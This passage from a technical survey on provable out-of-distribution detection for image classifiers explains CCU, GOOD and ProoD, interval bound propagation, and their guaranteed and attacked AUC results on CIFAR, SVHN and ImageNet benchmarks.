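CCU was nearly as accurate as the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 but 2.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, although Meinke and Hein describe it as having no loss in accuracy. CCU also gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, the level certified for noise. The guaranteed AUC on the noise balls was therefore 94.7 for CIFAR-10, although no attack brought the AUC below 100. With unaltered CIFAR-100 images as outliers, CCU's AUC was 94.2, close to the 95.3 of outlier exposure.

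### Ordinary images under small pixel changes

In 2020 Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CCU again and tested it on ℓ∞ balls. The results for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.01, were:

| Outliers | AUC, unaltered | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| House numbers | 97.1 | 14.8 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The guaranteed AUC was also 0 on every outlier collection for classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. The reasons differ between noise and ordinary images.

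For noise, the difficulty is the shape of the ball. A CCU certificate covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius r only if the certified ellipsoid is large enough to contain it. The conversion that Bitterwolf and colleagues used requires

$$R = r\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{\lambda_{\min}(C)}},$$

where D is the number of pixel values and $\lambda_{\min}(C)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The square root of 3,072 is already 55, and the smallest eigenvalue is tiny. The resulting R was so large that, even for noise, the upper bounds exceeded the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image. These bounds say little about CCU's actual robustness on noise, where the attacks found no weakness.

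A better conversion would not make CCU robust on ordinary images, because the attacks had already lowered its AUC to 23.3. The fault there lies with the density models, which are Gaussian mixtures. Meinke and colleagues later judged such mixtures "not powerful enough" for complex image classification. If the mixtures give an image of a harvester a high in-distribution density, CCU passes on the classifier's output almost unchanged, including any false confidence that an attack has produced.

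### What a guarantee at infinity is worth for bounded inputs

Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. The same limitation applies to CCU's theorem, which may require a distance from the training data that no valid image can reach.

Classifiers can also be overconfident at finite distances from the training data. Hein and colleagues multiplied each uniform noise image by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the images to the valid pixel range, which at this factor sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

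ACET reduced that share to 3.4%, although it uses an ordinary ReLU network that still becomes overconfident at infinity. The share was 50.2% for house numbers. CCU behaves correctly at infinity but has poor robustness on attacked photographs. So for a camera, the guarantee at infinity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behavior on real inputs.

It matters more for inputs without a natural upper limit, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the scaling theorem to networks that predict a disease score from a brain scan and a future date. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting behavior only a few years beyond the observed dates. Averaging several networks does not solve this. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that common uncertainty measures for ensembles of ReLU classifiers settle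 at fixed values as features become extreme.

Low confidence far from the data can also be the wrong goal. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a test with a periodic function whose training data covered 0.61 of a period. Once a model learns the periodic rule, it can answer many distant queries exactly. The answerable queries were farther from the training data on average than the unanswerable ones (1.16 against 0.82), so a detector based on distance would tend to reject queries the model could answer. Photographs of vehicles don't follow such a simple rule, but a tank in unfamiliar snow may be a milder case of the same problem.

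### Later guarantees

Some later methods achieve low confidence far from the training data without CCU's pair of mixtures. ProoD constrains the last layer of its discriminator. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) makes the variance of a Bayesian network's output grow with distance. Meinke and colleagues point out that such asymptotic Bayesian guarantees do not bound the confidence in a ball around an outlier.

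*Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) replaces the affine function on each ReLU region with a Gaussian and adds a small constant to every class density. Far from the training data, the densities approach this constant, so the class probabilities approach the class frequencies in the training set. The method needs no outliers for training, but its supporting simulations used two-dimensional data, where density estimation is far easier than for images.

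More recent work often measures density in the feature space of a trained network, as DUQ and DDU do. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, discard predictions for images in sparsely populated parts of that space and report higher accuracy on the rest. Their evidence is experimental. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a theoretical limit on the share of missed outliers, assuming that outliers become vanishingly rare close to known inputs. The limit applies to outliers as a group, and its assumption would be hard to check for harvesters and tanks.

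*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematics closest to CCU's. It fits one Gaussian per class to the output of a pretrained image encoder and derives an explicit ℓ2 radius within which the predicted label cannot change. The radius depends on the best class's lead over the runner-up, how quickly alterations can reduce that lead, and how much the encoder amplifies small changes. The fit need not be exact, because certified accuracy declines gradually as the features depart from a Gaussian mixture.

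This certificate can hold even when the label is wrong. If the classifier mistakes the harvester for a tank, the certificate may prove that it also labels every slightly altered image of that harvester a tank. CCU's corollary could in principle be applied to the same features to bound confidence instead. The bound would be useful only if the encoder mapped harvesters far from tanks and did not turn small pixel changes into large feature changes.

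## GOOD, interval bounds on confidence around outliers

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) is a training method that lowers a provable bound on confidence around each training outlier. Unlike CCU, it needs no density models, because it computes the bound from the classifier's weights using interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used IBP in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to train classifiers that provably keep the correct label under small pixel changes. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied it to outliers in 2020.

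### Passing a box through the network

IBP starts from a box of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a box that contains every value each layer's units can take on those inputs. For an image x and a radius ε, pixel value j ranges from $x_j - \varepsilon$ to $x_j + \varepsilon$, clipped to between 0 and 1 so that the box contains only valid images.

Let $l_{i-1}$ and $u_{i-1}$ be the lower and upper limits of the units in layer i − 1, and let layer i have weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$. Split the weights into a positive part $W_i^+ = \max(W_i, 0)$ and a negative part $W_i^- = \min(W_i, 0)$. The limits for layer i are then

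$$u_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_i^+ u_{i-1} + W_i^- l_{i-1} + b_i\big),$$

$$l_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_i^+ l_{i-1} + W_i^- u_{i-1} + b_i\big).$$

A unit's value before ReLU is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and the inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. It is smallest when these limits are swapped. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the largest and smallest values gives valid limits on the unit's output.

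Gowal and colleagues equivalently represent each interval by its center $m$ and half-width $r$. Before the ReLU, the new center is $Wm + b$ and the new half-width is $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For a small digit classifier, one round of training took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and two minutes with a rival method that uses more elaborate bounds.

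For example, if the input is (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the first value lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0.1, 0.3]. Two ReLU units have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 2) and no bias.

| Unit | Center | Half-width | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| 2 | −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | [−0.4, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |

Suppose there are two classes and the first logit exceeds the second by the sum of the two units. IBP shows that this difference is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so confidence is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.7})$ = 0.668.

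The true maximum is lower. Unit 1 reaches 0.5 only at the input (0.6, 0.1), where unit 2 is 0. Unit 2 reaches 0.2 only at (0.4, 0.3), where unit 1 is 0.1. The largest sum any single input produces is 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.622. IBP's bound is valid but too high because it adds two maxima that occur at different inputs.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Each layer receives a box from the layer before it, and the box includes combinations of values that no input can produce. The layer computes its worst case over these combinations too, so the box it passes on is even looser.

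Adding a second hidden layer to the example loosens the bound from 1.4 to 2.3 times the true maximum. The new layer has two ReLU units, which compute the sum of the first two units and their difference (unit 1 minus unit 2). The lead is now the first new unit minus the second. IBP puts the new units in [0.1, 0.7] and [0, 0.5], so its upper bound on the lead is 0.7, while the true maximum is 0.3.

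In a purely linear network, one can write down the gap exactly. With L layers and input half-widths ε, the true half-width and IBP's half-width of the output are

$$|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\varepsilon.$$

Positive and negative paths through the network can cancel on the left side, before the absolute value is taken, but not on the right. If each weight is randomly +1 or −1 and every layer has 512 units, the right side is about 28 times the left side for two layers, and each further layer multiplies that ratio by about 23.

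Training can remove much of this looseness. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in the training loss, so the network learned weights that make the bounds tight. They then compared IBP with a much slower verifier that searches exhaustively within a time limit. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, IBP gave an upper bound of 68.44% on the share of test images that could be misclassified, and the slower verifier lowered this only to 67.96%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP's bound was 55.88% and the slower verifier's was 49.98%.

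### From logit differences to a confidence bound

The probability of class k depends only on its leads over the other classes:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{l} \exp\big(-(f_k(x) - f_l(x))\big)}.$$

An upper bound on every lead therefore gives an upper bound on the probability. Let $w_k$ be the last layer's weights for class k, and let l and u (without indices) be the limits of the units that feed this layer. With $v = w_k - w_l$, the lead of class k over class l is at most

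$$\bar d_{kl} = v^+ u + v^- l + b_k - b_l.$$

Subtracting the weights first gives a tighter bound on the difference between two logits than bounding each logit separately. In the one-layer example, the logits could be $f_1 = 2h_1 + h_2$ and $f_2 = h_1$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two units. Bounding the logits separately gives $f_1 \le 1.2$ and $f_2 \ge 0.1$, so $f_1 - f_2$ is at most 1.1. Subtracting first gives $f_1 - f_2 = h_1 + h_2$, which is at most 0.7.

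The certificate then covers the whole ball:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{Conf}(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l \exp(-\bar d_{kl})}.$$

With ten classes, if no class can lead any other by more than 1, confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or 23%.

### The training loss

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that minimizing this bound directly failed numerically, because the possible leads are huge early in training. They used a simpler bound that depends only on the largest possible lead, $a = \max_{k,l} \bar d_{kl}$. Confidence anywhere in the ball is at most $e^a/K$, which reaches its minimum, 1/K, when all logits are equal throughout the ball. The loss for an outlier is

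$$L(x;\varepsilon) = \log\Big(\frac{a^2}{2} + 1\Big).$$

GOOD adds the average of this loss over the training outliers, times a weight κ, to the ordinary classification loss.

The logarithm stops the largest bounds from dominating training. The slope of the loss is $2a/(a^2+2)$, which is 0.002 at a = 1,000. For small a, the loss is close to $a^2/2$, so training continues to reduce bounds that are already low. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers that training became less stable without the logarithm, the square or both.

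Even so, applying the full loss from the start makes the classifier collapse to uniform predictions for every input, and it doesn't recover. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, training therefore began with a classifier that already had low confidence on unaltered outliers. ε rose steadily to its final value over about the first 200 of 900 epochs, and κ rose to 1 over about the first 300. Gowal and colleagues had also found it necessary to increase ε gradually.

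### GOOD80: certificates for the easier outliers

GOOD drew its training outliers from the same web collection as ATOM, so some of them show objects from CIFAR-10 classes. If the outliers for the vehicle classifier included a few unlabeled photographs of tanks, a loss that penalizes high confidence anywhere in a ball around each one would also lower confidence on real tanks.

The quantile variant deals with this by sorting the outliers in each batch by their loss at the full radius ε. GOOD80 applies this full loss to the 80% with the lowest loss and uses $L(x;0)$ for the rest. In a batch of 128 outliers, it penalizes the confidence bound around 102 of them and only the confidence on the unaltered image for the other 26. GOOD100 applies the full loss to every outlier, and GOOD0 applies it to none. ATOM drops its hardest candidates from training, whereas GOOD80 still trains on them with $L(x;0)$.

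### Results for house numbers and digits

The 2020 experiments used a radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.03 for house numbers (SVHN) and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. GOOD100 gave the best overall results on MNIST and SVHN, which look quite unlike most web photographs. The table shows GOOD100's performance on outlier collections that were not used in its training.

| Known data | Outliers | AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
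|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 images | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| House numbers | Classroom photographs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| House numbers | Smoothed noise | 96.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 images in gray | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Digits | Clothing | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |

The house-number classifier's guarantees are nearly perfect on photographs. Its average confidence was 91.5% on house numbers, while its average certified upper bound on confidence around CIFAR-10 images was 14.5%, so almost any threshold between these values would reject most altered photographs. Its clean accuracy was 96.3%, against 95.5% for an ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that smoothed noise is harder for it than photographs because house numbers are similarly smooth.

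GOOD100's guarantee on letters is much weaker than its ordinary performance. Although it was not trained on letters, its average confidence on them was only 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure. But the certified upper bound on its confidence around a letter averaged 99.2%, which rules out almost nothing. Looseness in IBP may explain part of this, but the attack also lowered the AUC to 53.8. A radius of 0.3 lets each pixel change by almost a third of the range from black to white, and some letters, such as "l", can pass for a digit without any change.

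### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a better model of the harvester problem, because its classes have close relatives among the outliers. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers and ε = 0.01, the results depended strongly on the quantile:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.1% | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
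| GOOD0 | 89.8% | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0 |
| GOOD40 | 89.5% | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD90 | 90.2% | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

GOOD100 has the highest guaranteed AUC but is much worse than an ordinary classifier at detecting unaltered outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered GOOD80 the best compromise. It detects unaltered outliers about as well as an ordinary classifier. Its guaranteed AUC of 42.3 is well above the attacked AUC of outlier exposure, so GOOD80 is provably more robust in this test.

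A guaranteed AUC of 42.3 is still far too low for a usable detector. GOOD80's average confidence on CIFAR-10 images was 64.1%, and its average certified bound around CIFAR-100 images was 64.4%, so the chimpanzee, with a certified bound of 22.7%, was a favorable case. For most operators, a threshold that accepts nearly all known vehicles would leave many harvesters without a guarantee of rejection.

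The attacked and guaranteed values are close, so they bound the true worst case tightly. For GOOD100, it lies between 54.2 and 54.7. The model's low guaranteed score is therefore due to the classifier, and a better verifier could hardly raise it.

The certificates also gave some guarantee at radii larger than the training radius. At ε = 0.03, three times the training radius, GOOD80's guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 images was 32.6. ACET was also trained for ε = 0.01, and its AUC under attack fell from 74.5 to 34.5 at the larger radius.

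### Why accuracy hardly suffered

GOOD80 matched the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy of 90.1%, although Meinke and colleagues later obtained lower accuracy when they retrained GOOD for comparison with ProoD. Certifying robustness on known classes lowers clean accuracy much more. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 (about 0.008), Bitterwolf and colleagues quote a clean accuracy of 71.2%, while the table in Gowal and colleagues gives 70.2% (an error of 29.84%).

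The difference probably arises because certifying a label is harder than certifying low confidence on an outlier. To certify a label, a classifier has to tell a truck from a car throughout the ball around every truck, using features that remain reliable in the worst case the interval bounds allow. For an outlier, it only has to keep the logits nearly equal throughout the ball, which it can do without making its predictions around real trucks any more stable. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used IBP on GOOD's known inputs, they obtained useful certificates only at very small radii.

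Certified training has since improved, but it still lowers clean accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the main methods automatically. On CIFAR-10, IBP reached 71.40% clean accuracy and was provably correct for all perturbations within a radius of 2/255 on 55.54% of test images. SABR, a newer method that propagates smaller boxes, reached 81.96% and 64.11%. These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, a common practice in the field that they showed inflates results.

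### "Worst case" near chosen outliers

When Bitterwolf and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, one reviewer called the phrase "worst case OOD detection" misleading because it suggests a guarantee for arbitrary outliers, while the actual guarantee holds only in balls around particular ones. The reviewer wrote that GOOD might, in principle, provide no extra robustness on a new kind of outlier.

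In their NeurIPS reply, Bitterwolf and colleagues agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and proposed "adversarially robust OOD detection" instead. They also agreed that carry-over from training outliers to new datasets is an empirical observation that nobody can prove. In response, the reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 8.

The carry-over varies a good deal in their own results. The table compares held-out images from the training collection with new collections:

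| Model | Guaranteed AUC, training collection | Guaranteed AUC, new collections |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD100, house numbers | 96.8 | 98.1 (CIFAR-10), 98.9 (classrooms) |
| GOOD80, CIFAR-10 | 55.9 | 42.3 (CIFAR-100), 38.0 (house numbers) |
| GOOD100, digits | 97.7 | 3.3 (letters), 1.8 (characters from 20 alphabets) |

The digit classifier was trained with web photographs as outliers, and its guarantees nearly vanished on handwriting, which supports the reviewer's concern. Likewise, good guarantees around sofas and animals would be little evidence that the vehicle classifier has good guarantees around farm machinery.

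The certificate for an image is valid whether or not the image resembles the training outliers, because IBP computes it separately for each image. However, the bound may not be low for images unlike those outliers. An operator also has to know that an image is an outlier before asking for low confidence around it, so the certificate can help test a classifier on chosen examples but can't identify outliers in deployment.

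A second reviewer asked about larger balls. The changes need not be invisible, since a harvester is still a harvester after visible changes. In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255. For house numbers, the guaranteed AUC at that radius was at least 96 on the photograph collections, up from about 40 for a model trained at 0.01. For CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC rose from 36.7 to 43.2 on CIFAR-100 images but fell from 34.4 to 17.9 on house numbers. These results don't show how such radii compare with the noise of a real sensor.

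The same reviewer asked about deeper networks. GOOD's CIFAR-10 network has eight layers with weights. A 20-layer network also trained successfully, but its guarantees were worse, possibly because of a poor training schedule. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the reviewers' verdict, asked Bitterwolf and colleagues to explain the difficulty with deeper models as a limitation.

### Verifying a detector after training

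Outlier exposure and ACET both have a guaranteed AUC of 0 in the 2020 experiments, and the first reviewer asked whether the detectors were really weak or only the proof was. As the ball around each outlier shrinks to a point, the true worst-case AUC approaches the ordinary AUC, so a good verifier should give nonzero values at tiny radii. Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced the radius from 0.1 by factors of ten. IBP first gave a nonzero value at $10^{-6}$ for ACET and $10^{-7}$ for outlier exposure, and an ordinary classifier needed an even smaller radius. Much of the failure therefore comes from IBP giving loose bounds on networks trained without it.

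Tighter methods track how units depend on the same inputs. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit by a linear function of the network's inputs, then takes that function's extreme value over the perturbation set. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) describes this method as central to many verifiers.

In the one-layer example, the second unit's value before the ReLU is $z = -x_1 + 2x_2$, which lies in [−0.4, 0.2]. On this interval, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 0.4)/3. The lead is therefore at most

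$$(x_1 - x_2) + \frac{-x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.4}{3} = \frac{2x_1 - x_2 + 0.4}{3}.$$

The maximum over the box is at (0.6, 0.1) and equals 0.5, the true value. Linear bounds are rarely exact in larger networks. Branch and bound can tighten them by splitting the problem into cases, such as z above and below zero, and bounding each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units.

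Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, applied a related method to outlier detection in networks trained without regard for verification. Their method treats each layer's computation as a constraint linking the layer's inputs to its outputs. It replaces these constraints with penalties for violating them, so that it can maximize over each layer separately. Every choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound, and the method searches for the lowest one. Linear penalties on an ordinary network amount to a linear relaxation like the one above. More general penalties can also handle random inputs and networks with random weights.

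The tests used three networks that randomly switch off units at prediction time and average the results, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers. At ε = 0.001, an earlier bound-propagation method gave a guaranteed AUC of 0 for all three networks, and the new method gave 25.6, 25.8 and 29.5. Attacks lowered the AUC to between 60.9 and 67.4. For the largest network, the median computing time was about seven minutes per image.

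This is real progress, but the ball is very small. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file, so the ball around a stored image contains no other image that such a file could store. GOOD80 has a higher guaranteed AUC, 42.3, at ten times the radius, although on a different network. The exact treatment of softmax also takes time proportional to $3^K$ for $K$ classes. That factor is about 59,000 for ten classes, and the computation is infeasible for a hundred.

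Berrada and colleagues also bounded the average confidence under random noise, which is closer to what a sensor produces than a worst-case alteration. They allowed any noise distribution that changes no pixel value by more than 0.04 and satisfies a limit on its tails. For a digit classifier, the guaranteed AUC was 5.4 when the method used only the range of the noise and 23.2 when it also used the tail limit.

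Newer verifiers mostly address known classes. *FocusBranch* (2026) combines linear bounds with branch and bound to prove that changing a few pixels cannot alter a label. Kaulen and colleagues used a general branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They found that a limit of 100 seconds identified the same best CIFAR-10 models, but checking the SABR models at 2/255 still took 227 hours. All these tools bound differences between logits, which GOOD's certificate also requires. It is unclear whether anyone has used them on an outlier detector.

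The attacked AUCs are upper limits on the guarantees that a better verifier could prove for the 2020 models. A perfect verifier could raise GOOD80's guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 images from 42.3 to at most 48.2. ACET's guarantee could improve the most, since its true worst-case AUC could be anywhere between 0 and 74.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues suspected that it was well below the attacked value, because ACET's gradients near outliers are often zero.

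## ProoD, a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

ProoD, short for "provable out-of-distribution detector", uses separate networks for two tasks that GOOD gives to one. GOOD's classifier must distinguish the classes and also have tight interval bounds, which rules out the deeper networks that classify best. Meinke and colleagues compute bounds only for a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution, so the classifier can have any architecture.

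### How the discriminator limits confidence

ProoD mixes the classifier's probabilities p(y|x, i) with the uniform distribution, as CCU does. The discriminator's output p(i|x) sets the weights, so ProoD needs no density models:

$$p(y|x) = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(i|x)\big).$$

If c(x) is the classifier's own confidence, the confidence of the combined model is

$$\mathrm{Conf}(x) = \frac{1}{K} + p(i|x)\Big(c(x)-\frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

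An attack may raise c(x), but never above 1. Let p be the certified maximum of the discriminator's output in the ball around an outlier. Setting c(x) to 1 then gives

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{Conf}(x') \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,p + \frac{1}{K}.$$

With ten vehicle types and p = 0.2, the bound is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. No alteration in the ball can raise ProoD's confidence on the harvester above 28%, even one that makes the classifier alone 100% confident in "tank".

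The two networks make up for each other's weaknesses. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give outliers low confidence, so an unaltered harvester should get low confidence even if the discriminator is wrong about it. If an attack raises the classifier's confidence, the discriminator still limits the combined confidence.

IBP also has an easier task in ProoD, which requires a bound on only one number. GOOD requires a bound on the lead of every class over every other class, which means 90 bounds for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the settings used for CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

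### Training in two stages

The discriminator computes a single logit g(x), and p(i|x) is $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Its training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\big(1+e^{\bar g(z_s)}\big),$$

where $x_r$ are in-distribution images, $z_s$ are training outliers and $\bar g(z_s)$ is IBP's upper bound on the logit within 0.01 of the outlier. Only the outlier term uses a bound. The in-distribution images stay unaltered, because ProoD makes no attempt to be robust around them.

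The discriminator has five layers with weights and is 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network. Its training was stable, whereas GOOD's sometimes fails. Meinke and colleagues also tried ten architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between size and guaranteed AUC, so using a larger discriminator is not an easy way to improve the guarantees.

In the second stage, the discriminator stays fixed while the classifier trains with the outlier exposure loss on the mixed output. Meinke and colleagues call this semi-joint training. The certificate depends only on the discriminator, so training the classifier cannot weaken the bound.

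### The bias shift Δ

The discriminator's loss gives in-distribution images and worst-case outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were outliers. As a result, p(i|x) tends to be low even for images from the known classes. If the classifier is 99% confident about a clear photograph of a tank but the discriminator gives it p(i|x) = 0.1, the final confidence is only 19%, and the photograph looks like an outlier.

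Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant Δ to the logit g after the first stage. This multiplies the odds that an input is in-distribution by $e^{\Delta}$, because g is the logarithm of those odds. For a perfect discriminator, Δ = 3 would be the right correction if in-distribution inputs outnumbered outliers by about 20 to 1. With Δ = 3, the tank's p(i|x) rises from 0.1 to 0.69 and its final confidence from 19% to 71%.

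The same shift weakens the certificate. For the harvester with p = 0.2, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 20.1 = 5.0, so p becomes 0.83. The bound goes from 0.28 to

$$0.9 \times 0.83 + 0.1 \approx 0.85.$$

Δ can't be learned during training, because training would keep increasing it to raise confidence on in-distribution images until the discriminator had no effect. Meinke and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier for each whole-number Δ from 0 to 6. Among those that beat outlier exposure on held-out images from the training outliers, they picked the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none beat it, they picked the one with the highest ordinary AUC. This gave Δ = 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of nine types of animals.

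### Negative final weights and low confidence at infinity

The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights. If $h_j(x) \ge 0$ are the ReLU outputs that feed it, then

$$g(x) = b - \sum_j e^{\theta_j} h_j(x),$$

where the parameters $\theta_j$ can take any value. Every active unit therefore lowers the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution.

As an input x moves outward to βx, the network eventually behaves as a single affine function, which is also why ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident. The last hidden outputs then have the form βUx + d, with a fixed matrix U and vector d. These outputs can't be negative, so no component of Ux can be negative, because the corresponding output would become negative for large β. If at least one component is positive, the corresponding output grows without limit. Its weight is negative, so g falls to minus infinity, p(i|x)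 falls to 0 and the confidence approaches 1/K.

The argument fails only if Ux = 0, in which case the last hidden outputs stop changing. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions with an attack designed to keep p(i|x) high far from the data. The probability still fell to zero in all 100 directions the attack found. They saw no loss of accuracy or detection performance from constraining the weights. As with CCU, though, the benefit for photographs is small.

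### Results at a radius of 0.01

Meinke and colleagues used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as training outliers for both CIFAR datasets, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that collection over offensive labels. They retrained the competing methods on the same outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the results were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
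|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.01% | 90.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 91.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| GOOD80, retrained | 87.39% | 76.7 | 57.1 | 47.1 |
| GOOD100, retrained | 86.96% | 67.8 | 49.7 | 48.1 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 62.9 | 57.8 | 57.1 |
| ProoD, Δ = 3 | 94.99% | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |

ProoD matches the ordinary classifier's accuracy and comes within 1.3 points of outlier exposure's AUC. Its guaranteed AUC is about the same as GOOD80's. Much of its accuracy advantage over GOOD probably comes from being able to use a modern network, since the ordinary classifier in the 2020 GOOD experiments reached only 90.1% accuracy.

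GOOD80 still has the better guarantee on some outliers. For photographs of classrooms, its guaranteed AUC is 70.6, while an attack lowers ProoD's to 59.7, so GOOD80 is provably more robust in that test. On house numbers, ProoD's guarantee is higher (53.3 against 43.4), although GOOD80's true worst case could be as high as 76.8.

The discriminator is a poor detector on its own, with an AUC of 62.9, but it has the highest guaranteed AUC in the table. Combining it with the classifier and applying the shift raises ordinary AUC by 27 points and lowers guaranteed AUC by 11 points.

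The next table compares datasets. Its last column gives the guarantees at a radius of 8/255 for the same models, which were trained only for a radius of 0.01.

| Known data | Outliers | AUC, outlier exposure | AUC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUC at 0.01 | Guaranteed AUC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.3 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
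| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 18.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 56.0 |

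The CIFAR-100 model is nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier (77.16% against 77.38%), but its guarantees are weak. Much of this is due to the large shift, Δ = 5, which raises a certified maximum of 0.2 to 0.97, so the bound rules out almost nothing. With CIFAR-10 images as the out-of-distribution data, the guaranteed AUC is 52.1 for the discriminator alone and 17.3 for the combined model.

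Results were better on Restricted ImageNet, where Meinke and colleagues believe they gave the first worst-case guarantees for high-resolution images. ProoD's accuracy was 97.25%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 96.34%. Flowers were the hardest natural outliers because the known classes include insects that often sit on flowers. A harvester in the kind of field where tanks appear poses a similar problem.

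Tripling the radius to 8/255 lowers the guarantees by only about seven points on CIFAR-10 and by 10 to 15 points on Restricted ImageNet. The certificates thus extend well beyond the training radius, as GOOD's did.

In these tests the guaranteed and attacked AUCs are usually close, except on uniform noise. For CIFAR-10, ProoD's AUC on noise was 94.7 under attack, while the guaranteed value was 35.0. The certificate assumes that an attack can make the classifier fully confident. The attacks on noise apparently didn't, though Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack might.

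### Adding a discriminator to an existing classifier

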